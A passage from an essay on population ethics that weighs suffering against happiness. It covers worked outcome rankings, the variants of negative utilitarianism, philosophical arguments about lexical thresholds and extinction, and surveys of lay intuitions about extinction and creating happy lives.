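How speculative an s-risk is also depends on how bad it has to be. Sotala and Gloor discuss an argument by Carl Shulman that total happiness would probably exceed total suffering if future civilisations were even slightly more inclined to produce intense pleasure than intense pain. If he is right, net suffering is less likely, but there could still be astronomical suffering alongside greater happiness. If one in a billion people in a civilisation of 10²³ had a terrible life, there would be 10¹⁴ terrible lives, about a thousand times the number of people who have ever lived. Someone could expect this without being very pessimistic, and many people would still call such a civilisation a triumph. A universe in which nearly everyone is in agony would be a disaster on almost any view, but it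 is much harder to show that such a universe is likely.

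## How much suffering outweighs how much happiness

To call a civilisation of 10²³ people a triumph when 10¹⁴ of them have terrible lives, we have to think that the happiness of the others makes up for this misery. A simple way to express such judgements is to give suffering a weight, *w*:

value = happiness − *w* × suffering

If *w* is 1, one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering. This is the total view, provided that a person's welfare is their happiness minus their suffering. If *w* is 3, it takes three units of happiness to make up for one of suffering. At any finite weight, enough happiness can make up for any amount of suffering, but no amount can if suffering has lexical priority.

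### Five outcomes

This example uses invented figures, in billions of welfare units. The happy people and the suffering people are different people, so all the suffering occurs in lives not worth living. In the extinction case, eight billion existing people die painlessly and lose five units of happiness each, or 40 billion in total. Because this is lost happiness, *w* doesn't multiply it.

| Outcome | Happiness | Suffering | Value at *w* = 1 | Value at *w* = 3 | Value at *w* = 200 |
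|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great future | 10,000 | 100 | 9,900 | 9,700 | −10,000 |
| Shortfall | 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 970 | −1,000 |
| Mixed outcome | 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | −5,000 | −990,000 |
| Misery | 0 | 10,000 | −10,000 | −30,000 | −2,000,000 |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 0 | −40 | −40 | −40 |

At *w* = 1, the mixed outcome is about five times as good as the shortfall, although it contains 500 times as much suffering. It is worse than the shortfall once *w* exceeds about 1.8, and worse than extinction once *w* exceeds about 2. Two people who agree about everything that happens in the mixed outcome could therefore disagree about whether it is a success or worse than extinction.

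The great future has 100 units of happiness for each unit of suffering, so it becomes worse than extinction only at a much higher weight, just above *w* = 100. The shortfall has the same ratio and becomes worse than extinction at *w* = 104. Making the great future a billion times larger would hardly change its threshold, because its happiness and suffering would grow together.

Strict negative utilitarianism, on which happiness counts for nothing and we should minimise suffering, ranks the outcomes in the same order as *w* = 200. A person-affecting view combined with the procreation asymmetry counts the misery of future people and the losses of existing people, but not the happiness of future people. It gives a different order, with the shortfall at −10, extinction at −40, the great future at −100, the mixed outcome at −5,000 and misery at −10,000.

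| View | Ranking from best to worst |
|---|---|
| *w* = 1 | Great future, mixed outcome, shortfall, extinction, misery |
| *w* = 3 | Great future, shortfall, extinction, mixed outcome, misery |
| *w* = 200 | Extinction, shortfall, great future, mixed outcome, misery |
| Strict negative utilitarianism | Extinction, shortfall, great future, mixed outcome, misery |
| Person-affecting view with the asymmetry | Shortfall, extinction, great future, mixed outcome, misery |

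Misery ranks last on every view, while the great future ranks first on two views and third on the others. None of these rankings accounts for how likely the outcomes are.

### Types of negative utilitarianism

The philosopher Karl Popper wrote in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) that one person's pleasure can't outweigh another's pain. In 1958 R. N. Smart gave the name "negative utilitarianism" to the theory that we should minimise suffering. Ord, in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*, distinguishes four versions:

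- Absolute: only suffering counts. This is the strict version above.
- Lexical: happiness counts too, but no amount of it can outweigh any suffering, however small.
- Lexical threshold: some amount of suffering is so bad that no happiness can outweigh it, but happiness can outweigh lesser suffering.
- Weak: happiness can outweigh any suffering, but suffering counts for more, as when *w* is 3.

To apply the threshold version, we need to know how suffering is distributed across people, not just the total. The great future's 100 billion units of suffering could be spread over 100 billion people whose lives are at −1, or concentrated in a billion people at −100. If the threshold is at −50, the great future could be better than extinction in the first case, but it is worse in the second.

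Someone can accept one of these rankings without being a utilitarian. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's “Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian”*, by the philosopher Magnus Vinding, notes that many people who give suffering extra weight also accept rules against killing or violating rights.

### Three thought experiments

In a thought experiment from the Center on Long-Term Risk, you can either die painlessly now or endure a week of the worst possible torture, followed by forty years of bliss in a virtual world. If you would rather die, you presumably think that forty years of bliss can't make up for a week of torture. Forty years is about 2,087 weeks, so on that view a week of torture is more than 2,087 times as bad as a week of bliss is good.

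This doesn't show that *w* is greater than 1, because torture might contain thousands of units of suffering for every unit of happiness in bliss. It also doesn't show that torture has lexical priority, since you might accept the torture in exchange for a million years of bliss, and some people would accept it for forty years.

The Center thinks even those people should hesitate to make the same trade for others. You might walk barefoot across hot sand to swim in the sea, and think the swim was worth the pain. But suppose you had a computer that could create separate moments of experience, and you could use 10% of its power to create painful moments on hot sand and 90% to create happy moments in the sea. No memory or anticipation would connect these moments, so the mind on the sand would never experience the swim. It is much less obvious that you should do this.

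Ord would probably reply that this case is about creating new experiences. Someone might refuse because they see no value in creating happy minds, even if they think happiness and suffering matter equally for people who already exist. The Center's other example avoids this problem. A thousand Buddhist monks are meditating in perfect contentment, and in ten minutes their temple will collapse and kill them all. You can't save them, but you could release a gas that would fill their last minutes with euphoria. Releasing it may be nice, but it doesn't seem urgent. If a gas would turn a thousand people's mild pain into agony, preventing its release would seem extremely urgent.

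The monks provide some evidence that raising people from contentment to euphoria matters less than sparing them agony. But contentment may already be a high level of happiness, in which case the example shows only that extra happiness matters less to people who are doing well. Ord suspects that many intuitions about suffering are really about helping whoever is worst off. He suggests testing this with a choice between sparing a very fortunate person some minor suffering and giving some happiness to someone whose life is wretched. Choosing to help the wretched person would show that you care about more than relieving suffering.

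### Mogensen's argument for a threshold

In *The weight of suffering*, Mogensen (2022) derives a lexical threshold from premises that don't include one. The conclusion is that some lives are so terrible that no number of happy lives could make up for adding even one of them, though he doesn't claim that we should accept it.

One premise is that ten billion lives of excruciating agony are worse than any number of lives that are not quite worth living. Tim Mulgan called the opposite claim, that enough of these slightly bad lives would be worse, the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Anyone who adds up welfare with a finite *w* has to accept it. If a tortured life is at −1,000 and a slightly bad life at −1, more than ten trillion slightly bad lives are worse than ten billion tortured ones.

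The other main premise is that enough slightly bad lives can always outweigh the value of adding any number of happy lives. Mogensen also assumes transitivity, which the small steps from torture to headaches relied on too, and two other structural principles:

- Completeness: of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other.
- Separability: adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change which side is better.

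He first shows that a single tortured life is worse than any number of slightly bad ones. If it weren't, then by completeness one tortured life would be at least as good as some number of slightly bad lives, say a thousand. By separability, two tortured lives would be at least as good as one tortured life and a thousand slightly bad ones, which would be at least as good as two thousand slightly bad ones. If we repeat this step, ten billion tortured lives would be at least as good as ten trillion slightly bad ones, which contradicts the first premise.

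Suppose we add a million wonderful lives to the world. By the second premise, also adding some number of slightly bad lives, perhaps a billion, would make the addition bad overall. One tortured life is worse than those billion lives, so adding it in their place would be even worse. The same reasoning works for any number of wonderful lives.

#### Ways out

Mogensen thinks the most serious problem with the conclusion is that it appears to make extinction desirable, since some future lives will almost certainly be terrible. We could avoid this by setting the threshold so low that perhaps nobody will ever fall below it. We could also have reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on the value of populations, such as Frick's or Scheffler's.

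Giving up completeness doesn't help much, because the remaining premises still imply that no number of happy lives could make up for ten billion tortured ones. Mogensen cites an estimate of 10²⁸ future people. With that many people, the expected number of tortured lives stays below ten billion only if each person's chance of such a life is less than one in 10¹⁸.

A simpler response is to accept the Reverse Repugnant Conclusion. Mogensen reports that the economists Charles Blackorby, Walter Bossert and David Donaldson see nothing repugnant about it. People willing to add up harms will find this easier, since they already accept that enough headaches can be worse than torture.

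We could also reject the second main premise and say that some lives are so good that no number of slightly bad lives could outweigh them. Mogensen illustrates this with a theory that gives each life two scores, the first for deeply important things, such as autonomy and meaning, and the second for more trivial ones. We add up each score across lives and use the second total only to break ties in the first. If a wonderful life is (5, 0), a tortured life (−10, 0) and a slightly bad life (0, −1), three wonderful lives outweigh one tortured life, and a single wonderful life outweighs any number of slightly bad ones. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a related theory in which small differences in the first score don't automatically determine which outcome is better.

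This choice affects how we should judge the world today. Mogensen cites estimates of ten thousand trillion ants and hundreds of trillions of bristlemouth fish. A cod may lay a million or more eggs, and nearly all the young die early. If most of these brief lives are slightly bad, and enough slightly bad lives can outweigh any number of wonderful ones, suffering may already outweigh happiness. On the theory with two scores, good human lives could still make the world good on balance.

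#### The child in Omelas

Some philosophers argue for a threshold using cases like Ursula K. Le Guin's story about Omelas, a city whose happiness depends on keeping one child in a filthy room. Some citizens leave when they learn about the child. Mogensen thinks we sympathise with them because the city wrongs the child by using her, which doesn't imply that her suffering outweighs everyone else's happiness. The child is no better off after they leave. He would not find it obvious that we should rescue her if she lived far away and the city's happiness didn't depend on her misery, but rescuing her would destroy that happiness.

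In the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Comments on Mogensen's “The weight of suffering”*, Vinding replies that the child's suffering, though horrific, is far from the worst possible, so a threshold could lie at much worse suffering. He also argues that the threshold doesn't by itself make extinction desirable. It compares terrible lives only with happy ones, not with other evils such as murder, so someone might still think that killing everyone would be worse than allowing some terrible lives. This is a good reply for violent extinction. But if everyone freely stopped having children, no murder would count against extinction, and Vinding questions whether it would then be bad.

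### Vinding's astronomical atrocities

Vinding, who defends a lexical threshold in *Suffering-Focused Ethics* (Vinding, 2020), asks whether any amount of good could outweigh the extreme and incessant suffering of trillions of beings. In *Critique of MacAskill's “Is It Good to Make Happy People?”* he calls this the "Astronomical Atrocity Problem". He thinks it matters in practice because a very large civilisation would probably contain a vast amount of extreme suffering, even if only a tiny share of its inhabitants suffered.

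On the total view, enough happiness can outweigh any amount of suffering. Suppose a trillion people are tortured, at −1,000 each, and slightly more than 10¹⁵ people who are already very happy become happier by one unit each. The total view counts this as an improvement. Even at *w* = 100, a hundred times as many happy people would be enough. Vinding's example shows that the total view has a consequence at least as hard to accept as giving up a paradise to prevent one pinprick, the case its defenders usually raise against suffering-focused views.

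Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, holds that we should put the interests of those in extreme suffering before anything else. Ord distrusts intuitions like this about large numbers, because we find it hard to feel any difference between the suffering of a million people and that of a billion. We may therefore fail to appreciate how much happiness 10¹⁵ people would gain. But we are just as bad at imagining a trillion victims, so we may underestimate the suffering too. If we imagine a single victim instead, only the number of people made happier is large. Someone who still thinks that no number of slightly happier people could make up for one person's torture can't have been misled by the number of victims.

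### Ord's objections

Ord imagines a utopia full of love and joy that is about to lose almost everything good, leaving its inhabitants with only the mild pleasures of muzak and potatoes. Nobody would suffer, so according to absolute negative utilitarianism, it makes no difference whether we prevent the loss. The lexical version counts happiness only when suffering is equal, so it favours keeping the utopia. But if keeping it meant that one inhabitant would prick a thumb on a rose, the lexical version implies that we should reduce everyone to muzak and potatoes to prevent it.

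Knutsson, who doubts that positive welfare exists, would deny that the inhabitants lose anything that is good for them. In *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019), he says even his major accomplishments have mostly brought him relief. He accepts that other people describe their experiences differently, and isn't sure what more anyone could say to settle the disagreement. Most readers will think some experiences are good in themselves, and for them Ord's example is a strong objection to both versions.

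Ord directs his main argument at every version, including the weak one. People often accept suffering for the sake of happiness, such as when they sprint for a bus to get to the theatre. Suppose everyone could accept 5 units of suffering in exchange for 10 units of happiness. Each person would be 5 units better off, but a negative utilitarian with *w* = 3 would value the exchange at 10 − (3 × 5) = −5 and would have to prevent it.

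We can avoid this by applying the weight to whole lives. We first work out each person's lifetime welfare at *w* = 1, then give extra weight only to lives that fall below zero overall. Anything that benefits everyone then makes the outcome better. Mogensen's threshold also concerns lifetime welfare. The drawback is that a year of agony in a long and otherwise happy life gets no extra weight, even though such agony is what makes many people sympathetic to suffering-focused views.

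Ord also argues that, if most lives contain more bad than good, a murder is good for its victim and the best health system is one that saves few lives. This argument applies to strict negative utilitarians and to anyone who thinks most lives are worse than nothing. But someone who sets *w* at 3 and thinks most people have ten times as much happiness as suffering has good reason to want hospitals to save lives.

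### The sequence argument against lexical priority

Ord's objection to lexical thresholds resembles the argument about torture and headaches, but his series of ever milder pains runs from agony down to a pinprick. If each pain is only finitely many times as bad as the next, agony is only finitely many times as bad as a pinprick. For example, if there are 1,000 steps and each pain is 1% worse than the next, agony is 1.01¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 21,000, times as bad as a pinprick. The agony of a million people is then as bad as about 21 billion pinpricks. If one happy year outweighs one pinprick, about 21 billion happy years could outweigh that agony.

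To keep the threshold, we apparently have to say that one of these barely noticeable steps makes a pain infinitely worse, that adding one more pinprick to a large number of pinpricks makes things infinitely worse, or that happiness can add only a limited amount of value. Ord finds all three claims very unintuitive.

In *Value Superiority*, Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish strong from weak superiority. Applied to harms, one harm is strongly worse than another if any amount of it is worse than any amount of the other, and weakly worse if some amount of it, perhaps a large one, is worse than any amount of the other. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Lexical views without abrupt breaks* uses a result by Arrhenius and Rabinowicz to show that the last step of the sequence argument doesn't follow.

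An example with three harms and invented numbers shows why. Each new case of severe or mild pain adds less badness than the one before, and the total never exceeds a limit.

| Harm | Badness of one case | Limit for any number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Agony | 6 | None |
| Severe pain | 3 | 10 |
| Mild pain | 1 | 5 |

Enough cases of severe pain are worse than one case of agony, because their total badness can rise above the agony's 6. Enough cases of mild pain are worse than one case of severe pain, because their total can rise above the severe pain's 3. But no number of mild pains is worse than one case of agony, because their total can't rise above 5. Mild pains can therefore outweigh one case of severe pain, but not the several cases needed to outweigh the agony.

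This series still has a break, since several cases of severe pain are worse than any amount of mild pain. *Millian Superiorities* shows that we can't avoid breaks of this weaker type, but that they are less drastic than critics claimed.

The limits are hard to justify, though. They imply that the trillionth person in severe pain adds almost nothing to the total, although the pain is as bad for that person as for the first. They also violate separability, because how much one more victim matters depends on how many others there are. Mogensen's first step uses completeness and separability to turn a weak priority into a strong one, so someone who answers the sequence argument with limits can't also use Mogensen's argument to support a threshold.

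Supporters who keep separability face a sharper break. *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean Views* argues that if the differences between possible lives are small enough, theories that give lives two or more scores imply that one life at some good level is not worse than a population of slightly less good lives, however large. The Center for Reducing Suffering replies that such breaks are less strange than they sound, since a very slightly bad experience is already worse than any number of neutral ones. But neutral experiences aren't bad at all, so it is no surprise that no number of them is as bad as a slightly bad one. It is much harder to explain why one pain should be infinitely worse than another that feels almost the same.

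Because absolute negative utilitarianism adds up all pains, it avoids the sequence argument but can favour a century of torture over enough minor pains. Vinding points out in the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson* that classical utilitarianism, which sets *w* at 1, has the same implication when these are the only harms at stake.

### Destroying the world

The most common objection to negative utilitarianism is that it implies we should painlessly kill everyone if we could, because the dead don't suffer. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius raised this objection against his own theory in 1955, three years before R. N. Smart published it in English. Ord adds that a strict negative utilitarian would accept even a violent end to the world if it caused less suffering than everyday life would have.

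Knutsson replies that traditional utilitarianism, which also sets *w* at 1, has similar implications. Suppose eight billion people each have 50 units of welfare ahead of them, and someone can painlessly kill them and replace them with eight billion people who will have 51 units each. If there is no better option, traditional utilitarianism implies that the killing is right, even if the people killed were living in a paradise without suffering. It also implies that killing everyone without replacing them could be right if the future would otherwise contain more suffering than happiness. In the five-outcome example, extinction is better than misery by 9,960 at *w* = 1.

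A traditional utilitarian might answer that nobody is ever likely to be able to improve the world this way. Knutsson thinks a negative utilitarian can say the same. Killing all humans could leave more room for suffering wild animals, and even if every sentient being on Earth died, new ones could evolve. Supporters of either theory also have practical reasons to cooperate with others, and they can recommend following ordinary rules against killing because this usually has better results. Knutsson considers it a mistake to reject negative utilitarianism in favour of traditional utilitarianism because of this objection, unless someone can show that traditional utilitarianism handles it better.

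He goes further and finds killing to prevent suffering less objectionable than killing to create happiness. His examples of killing to prevent suffering are putting down an injured animal and a police officer shooting someone who is about to kill. But the animal benefits from being put down, and the officer shoots the attacker. Most of the people who would die if someone ended the world want to live and are not attacking anyone. The examples make it plausible that preventing harm can justify some killings, but not that it could justify killing everyone.

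His comparison weakens Ord's case, since Ord is very sympathetic to utilitarianism. But it doesn't help against someone who rejects both killings because they think killing innocent people is wrong whatever the consequences.

### Whether happiness and suffering share a scale

Every value in the five-outcome example assumes that we can measure happiness and suffering in the same units and add them up across people. Knutsson (2016) gives the example of Ann, who suffers, and Ben, Chloe and Diana, who are happy. If Ann is at −2 and the others are at +1 each, the total is +1. The total stays positive if we double all four numbers, but becomes −1 if we double only Ann's. To call the group happy on balance, we need to know how her suffering compares with their happiness. The comparison can be rough, but it has to reflect something real about the four people.

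Many economists doubt that we can objectively compare amounts of happiness and suffering. Two metres and one metre add up to three metres whoever measures them, but there is no obvious equivalent for the pain of a broken leg and the pleasure of a concert. Parfit thought that a pleasure is greater than a pain if we have reason to choose having both over having neither. On his definition, calling one greater is already a value judgement. Knutsson believes that claims about whether a large population is happy on balance usually involve value judgements too.

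He cites two experts, F. Bailey Norwood and Sara Shields, who rated the lives of American farm animals from −10 to +10. Norwood gave chickens raised for meat +3, while Shields gave them −8. With about nine billion of these chickens a year, the total would be +27 billion on his score and −72 billion on hers. They may disagree partly about what the birds feel, but even if they agreed on that, they could still disagree about which pains the pleasures make up for.

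The same problem affects the meaning of *w*. If we choose a unit of suffering three times as large, the mixed outcome contains about 1,667 units instead of 5,000, and setting *w* at 3 gives the same values that *w* = 1 gave before. Unless we know what a unit is, we can't tell whether someone who accepts *w* = 1 disagrees with someone who accepts *w* = 3.

Ord argues against weak negative utilitarianism that if one unit of suffering is by definition as morally bad as one unit of happiness is good, *w* has to be 1. He also considers defining the units by how much they affect a person's own welfare, but then a weight above 1 faces his objection about exchanges that benefit everyone. This is a fair challenge, but *w* = 1 needs a definition of the units too. If the units are moral ones, even someone who thinks it takes a million happy years to make up for a day of torture accepts *w* = 1. So we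 can't tell how much happiness it takes to outweigh torture just from a theory being called symmetric.

Strict negative utilitarians don't have to compare suffering with happiness, but they still have to compare one person's agony with many people's mild pain. In the person-affecting ranking, the shortfall is better than extinction because 10 units of future suffering are less than the 40 units that existing people lose by dying early. If the suffering is five times as bad as we assumed, extinction is better.

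We can rank a few of the outcomes without deciding how much happiness makes up for how much suffering, as long as we can tell which has more of each. The great future is better than the mixed outcome because it has as much happiness and less suffering. The mixed outcome is better than the misery outcome because it has more happiness and less suffering. But extinction has less happiness and less suffering than the great future, the shortfall or the mixed outcome. To decide whether it is better than any of them, we need an exchange rate between happiness and suffering, or a view that gives one of the two no weight.

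## What people say when asked to compare these outcomes

Philosophers often make claims about what most people think of extinction, suffering and lives that are never lived, usually without survey evidence. Parfit believed that killing the last 1% of humanity would make a greater difference than killing the first 99%, and he expected most people to disagree. Psychologists have since tested his prediction, along with common claims about creating people and about how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering.

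### Parfit's comparison in five versions

Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, gave 1,251 members of the British public one of five versions of Parfit's comparison:

- Basic: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, or one that kills everyone.
- Zebras: the catastrophes kill 80% or all of the world's zebras.
- Sterilisation: nobody dies, but 80% or all of the world's people become unable to have children.
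- Reminder: the basic version, plus a request to remember that humanity could have a long future unless it goes extinct.
- Utopia: unless everyone dies, humanity lasts for a very long time in a future without war, crime or depression.

The researchers used 80% instead of 99% to make recovery more plausible. Participants first ranked the three outcomes. Those who put no catastrophe first and extinction last then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and the 80% catastrophe or the one between the 80% catastrophe and extinction. The researchers repeated the experiment with 855 Americans, and ran two of the versions with 196 Oxford students. These percentages of participants thought the step to extinction was the greater one:

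| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | – |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | – |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | – |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% |

Parfit correctly predicted that most people would disagree with him. With eight billion people, the first step in the basic version kills 6.4 billion and the second kills the remaining 1.6 billion. If only deaths count, the first step is four times as bad as the second, compared with 99 times in Parfit's version. The smaller ratio should have made it easier to agree with him that the second step is worse, but fewer than a quarter of the British participants did.

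The percentages leave out everyone who ranked the outcomes in another order, which was 44 of the 257 people in the British basic group. Some of them may have thought extinction was better than living through the aftermath of a catastrophe, which would put them close to the pro-extinctionists, but the researchers didn't ask them the second question.

Schubert and colleagues think people give the usual answer partly because they focus on the victims. Most of us feel less strongly about zebras than about people, and sterilisation kills nobody. When the question was about zebras or sterilisation, about twice as many British participants chose the step to extinction. In the American sample, the effect of sterilisation fell just short of statistical significance. The answers about zebras could also be explained by the fact that many people care more about the survival of an animal species than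 about its individual members. And sterilising everyone harms existing people too, because the last generation would have nobody younger to look after them.

The reminder doubled the share in both countries, probably because many participants had not been thinking about the distant future. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted.

The utopia version had the largest effect, but it changed several things at once. It guaranteed that humanity would recover from the 80% catastrophe, which the basic version left open, and it made the future wonderful. It also told participants that if everyone died, "all of human knowledge and culture will be lost forever". Someone who agrees with Frick or Knutzen that extinction destroys more than welfare could choose the step to extinction for that reason alone, so the 77% may not all support the total view.

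Schubert and colleagues also tested 71 people who named reducing existential risk as their most important cause. In the basic version, 24 of the 28 who gave the expected ranking thought the step to extinction was greater. They agreed with Parfit without needing a description of utopia, though many had probably already read his argument.

No version described the survivors' descendants as miserable. In a separate survey of 183 Americans, people who expected a better future also tended to think extinction would be worse (correlation 0.51). This suggests that describing a bleak enough future might have reduced the share who agreed with Parfit.

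### Extinction compared with other problems

Newer surveys measure how important people think extinction is compared with ordinary public concerns. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports studies from 2022 to 2024 in the United States and China. In each country, between 66% and 70% of participants said it would be bad if humans went extinct in the next hundred years, between 6% and 9% said it would be good, and the rest said neither.

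The American participants most supported three reasons why extinction would be bad: it would destroy all human progress, break our duty to protect future generations, and cause pain to the people who died. Their emphasis on progress is closer to Knutzen's view than to Parfit's argument about happy lives.

When Coleman and colleagues asked 185 Americans about extinction on its own, 63% agreed that reducing the risk should be "the very highest priority of governments and society in general". But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of only transport and car crashes.

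The median American in the smaller group put the probability of extinction this century at 5%, but thought it would have to be 30% for prevention to be the top priority. The median Chinese participant gave 15% and 40%. Even counting only deaths, a 5% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 400 million expected deaths, so giving no weight to missing lives can't fully explain why people rank extinction so low. They may doubt that we can do much about it. Although 92% of the Americans said humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly, a slight reduction might not seem worth much money.

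The researchers also tried to change people's priorities. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half first said how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. Their median threshold for extinction was then 9.5%, compared with 20% for the others, but they were no more willing to put preventing extinction ahead of issues such as healthcare. In another experiment, with 568 Americans, half took a short course on multiplying a disaster's probability by its harm, but this didn't change their priorities either.

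Coleman and colleagues suggest that these priorities may be relatively fixed. But the untreated groups in the two experiments answered similar questions quite differently. On a scale from −3 (strongly prefer the other issue) to +3 (strongly prefer preventing extinction), one group averaged +0.54 and the other −0.68, so it is hard to tell which issue the public would put first.

### How many people have to be happy

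*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments with 5,776 participants. One experiment divided 474 Americans into two groups. The first group imagined a world of 1,000 people, some of whom always felt as if they were falling in love while the others always felt as if they were being tortured. Participants said what percentage of the people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world existed, and their average answer was about 76%. The second group imagined that everyone in the world was happy part of the time and tortured the rest of the time. On average, they said people would have to be happy 75% of the time.

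Daniel's universe, with a quarter full of suffering and the rest full of happiness, would be almost exactly on the average participant's borderline. A civilisation in which one life in a thousand is terrible would be far above that borderline, even though it could contain an astronomical amount of suffering.

An average of 75% means that participants wanted about three happy people for each unhappy one. They might have given suffering extra weight, or they might have thought torture was more intense than falling in love. To find out, Caviola and colleagues gave 356 other Americans a scale from −100 for the worst suffering imaginable to +100 for the greatest bliss, where +1 or −1 was barely different from feeling nothing. Each participant considered one combination of happiness and suffering, each of which was either mild or extreme.

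In this table, mild states count as 1 and extreme states as 100. The last column gives the weight *w* at which happiness minus *w* times suffering is zero for the average answer.

| Happiness | Suffering | Share of happy people participants wanted | Share needed on the total view | Implied *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme | Extreme | 72% | Just over 50% | 2.6 |
| Mild | Mild | 65% | Just over 50% | 1.8 |
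| Mild | Extreme | 82% | Just over 99% | 0.05 |
| Extreme | Mild | 62% | About 1% | About 160 |

Participants wanted a higher proportion of happy people when the suffering was extreme, but no single weight on suffering comes close to fitting all four answers. When the world contained barely happy people and people in the worst agony imaginable, the average participant accepted 18% in agony, although on the total view less than 1% would be acceptable. When the happy people were in bliss and the others were barely unhappy, participants still wanted a clear majority in bliss. They don't seem to have multiplied the number of people by how good or bad their lives were. Perhaps many of them felt that most people in a good world should be happy.

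In another experiment, 278 Americans considered an imaginary world where people were either mildly happy or mildly unhappy. The two states were exactly equally intense, so an hour of each would feel neutral overall. On average, participants still wanted about 62% of the people to be happy. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants answered either 50% or 51%, so many people gave suffering no extra weight when it was as intense as happiness.

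An earlier pilot by the psychologists Rozin and Royzman, described by Caviola and colleagues, produced far more extreme answers. Participants could press a button that would give one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure, and all of them refused. When asked how many minutes of pleasure would change their minds, nobody gave a figure below 800. In another version, the pleasure went to ten people for a minute each, and all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

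The pilot had only 14 participants. They said what they would do, while participants in the experiments with imaginary worlds judged which worlds were worth having. Someone might think a world with a little pain and a lot of pleasure is good, but refuse to hurt a stranger to create it.

### Adding a happy person

Caviola and colleagues then asked whether creating people makes the world better or worse. In one experiment, 157 Americans imagined a world of a million people at level 0. They rated the effect of adding one person at +100 and of adding one at −100, on a scale from 1 (much worse) to 7 (much better), with 4 as the midpoint. The average was 5.06 for the happy person and 3.08 for the unhappy one, so participants thought adding the happy person was about as good as adding the unhappy person was bad. They also thought adding someone at level 0 was slightly good.

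A second experiment, with 369 Americans, used either an empty world or one with ten billion people at level 0.

| World | Adding a happy person | Adding an unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Empty | 5.64 | 2.38 |
| Ten billion people | 4.74 | 3.14 |

The ratings for happy and unhappy people were again about equally far from the midpoint. This is evidence against the claim that most people are neutral about creating happy lives. But it doesn't fully support the total view, on which a happy life adds just as much to a full world as to an empty one.

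These results are hard to reconcile with the earlier ones. If suffering counts for more than happiness when we judge a whole world, it should presumably also count for more when we add one person. Bruers (2025) notes this apparent contradiction in *Evaluation 1 of "Population ethical intuitions"*, written for The Unjournal, which commissions public evaluations of research.

In comments quoted by Reinstein, who works with The Unjournal, Bruers suggests that participants may see some worlds as neither positive nor negative. The researchers asked how many people had to be happy for a world to be "overall positive", but not how many had to be unhappy for it to be "overall negative". Someone who would answer 62% to both questions treats happiness and suffering alike, and sees the worlds in between as neutral. If many participants think this way, the first set of experiments doesn't show that they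 give suffering extra weight. Asking both questions would test this.

Bruers is only weakly confident that people reject the procreation asymmetry. He expects their answers to depend on which other populations they could choose, and suspects that more people would accept the asymmetry if it helped them avoid the Repugnant Conclusion.

### The couple deciding about a third child

McMahan wrote that common sense supports the asymmetry. Spears (2019), in *The Asymmetry of Population Ethics*, tested this by describing a happy family with two children, whose parents see reasons for and against having a third and haven't decided. Participants read several possible facts about the family and said whether each was a moral reason for having the child, a moral reason against, or irrelevant.

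In two surveys, of 232 and 186 people, about 74% said that a very good life for a child would be a reason to have the child, and that a very bad life would be a reason not to. Just 12.5% in the first survey and 15.1% in the second thought that only the very bad life mattered.

Aaron (2022), in *Reply to Spears's 'The Asymmetry of Population Ethics'*, argues that these answers don't show what Spears thinks they show. The child might make its parents and siblings happier. Learning that the child will be very happy might also relieve the couple's worry that it would be ill. Or the child's happiness might make up for the bad things in its life without being a reason to create it, which is similar to Pummer's view. People who accept the asymmetry could have any of these thoughts and still choose "a reason in favour", because the survey offered no better option.

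Aaron also points to another of Spears's surveys, which told each participant that the child's life would be at a particular level between 0 and 10. Even at level 10, at most about 47% called this a reason to have the child. Spears did test a version saying that everyone else would be just as well off whether or not the parents had the child, and it made no difference. Aaron replies that the parents in the story might not know this.

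Caviola and colleagues' empty-world scenario avoids several of these problems, because it has no parents or siblings to consider and no doubt about how happy the new person will be. Participants also judge whether the world would be better, rather than what a couple has reason to do. The scenario is therefore better evidence about whether people think the absence of happy lives is a loss.

Spears (2022), in *Reply to Aaron*, accepts that almost certainly none of his figures matches the true share of people who find the asymmetry plausible. But he says that an intuition is supposed to come before theory, and asks whether the asymmetry is an intuition if it takes so much philosophy to isolate it. He also claims that its supposed intuitiveness is the only thing in its favor. This goes too far, since Frick and others have offered explanations of why it might be true, although these are less persuasive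 to someone who doesn't already find it intuitive.

### When more happy people stop being better

Someone can think it is good to add one happy person without wanting a vast population of happy people. Caviola and colleagues asked 789 Americans to choose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times as large as the other. Everyone in both was equally happy or equally unhappy, and neither had problems with resources or overpopulation. Participants answered on a scale from 1 (strong preference for the smaller civilisation) to 7 (strong preference for the larger one).

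| Sizes compared | Happy civilisations | Unhappy civilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 and 10,000 | 5.12 | 3.04 |
| 1 million and 10 million | 4.33 | 2.56 |
| 1 billion and 10 billion | 3.71 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred ten thousand happy people to one thousand, but slightly preferred one billion happy people to ten billion. Their preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers rose. So most of them would probably not see an unsettled galaxy as an enormous loss, although they might see a galaxy full of misery as an enormous disaster. Some participants said they worried about overcrowding despite the instructions, so their answers may not show what they think about happiness alone.

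Participants also cared about average welfare, sometimes with strange results. They preferred to add suffering people to a miserable world if the newcomers suffered less than the people already there, because this raised the average. When the researchers encouraged them to reflect, they gave more weight to total welfare.

### What the answers are evidence of

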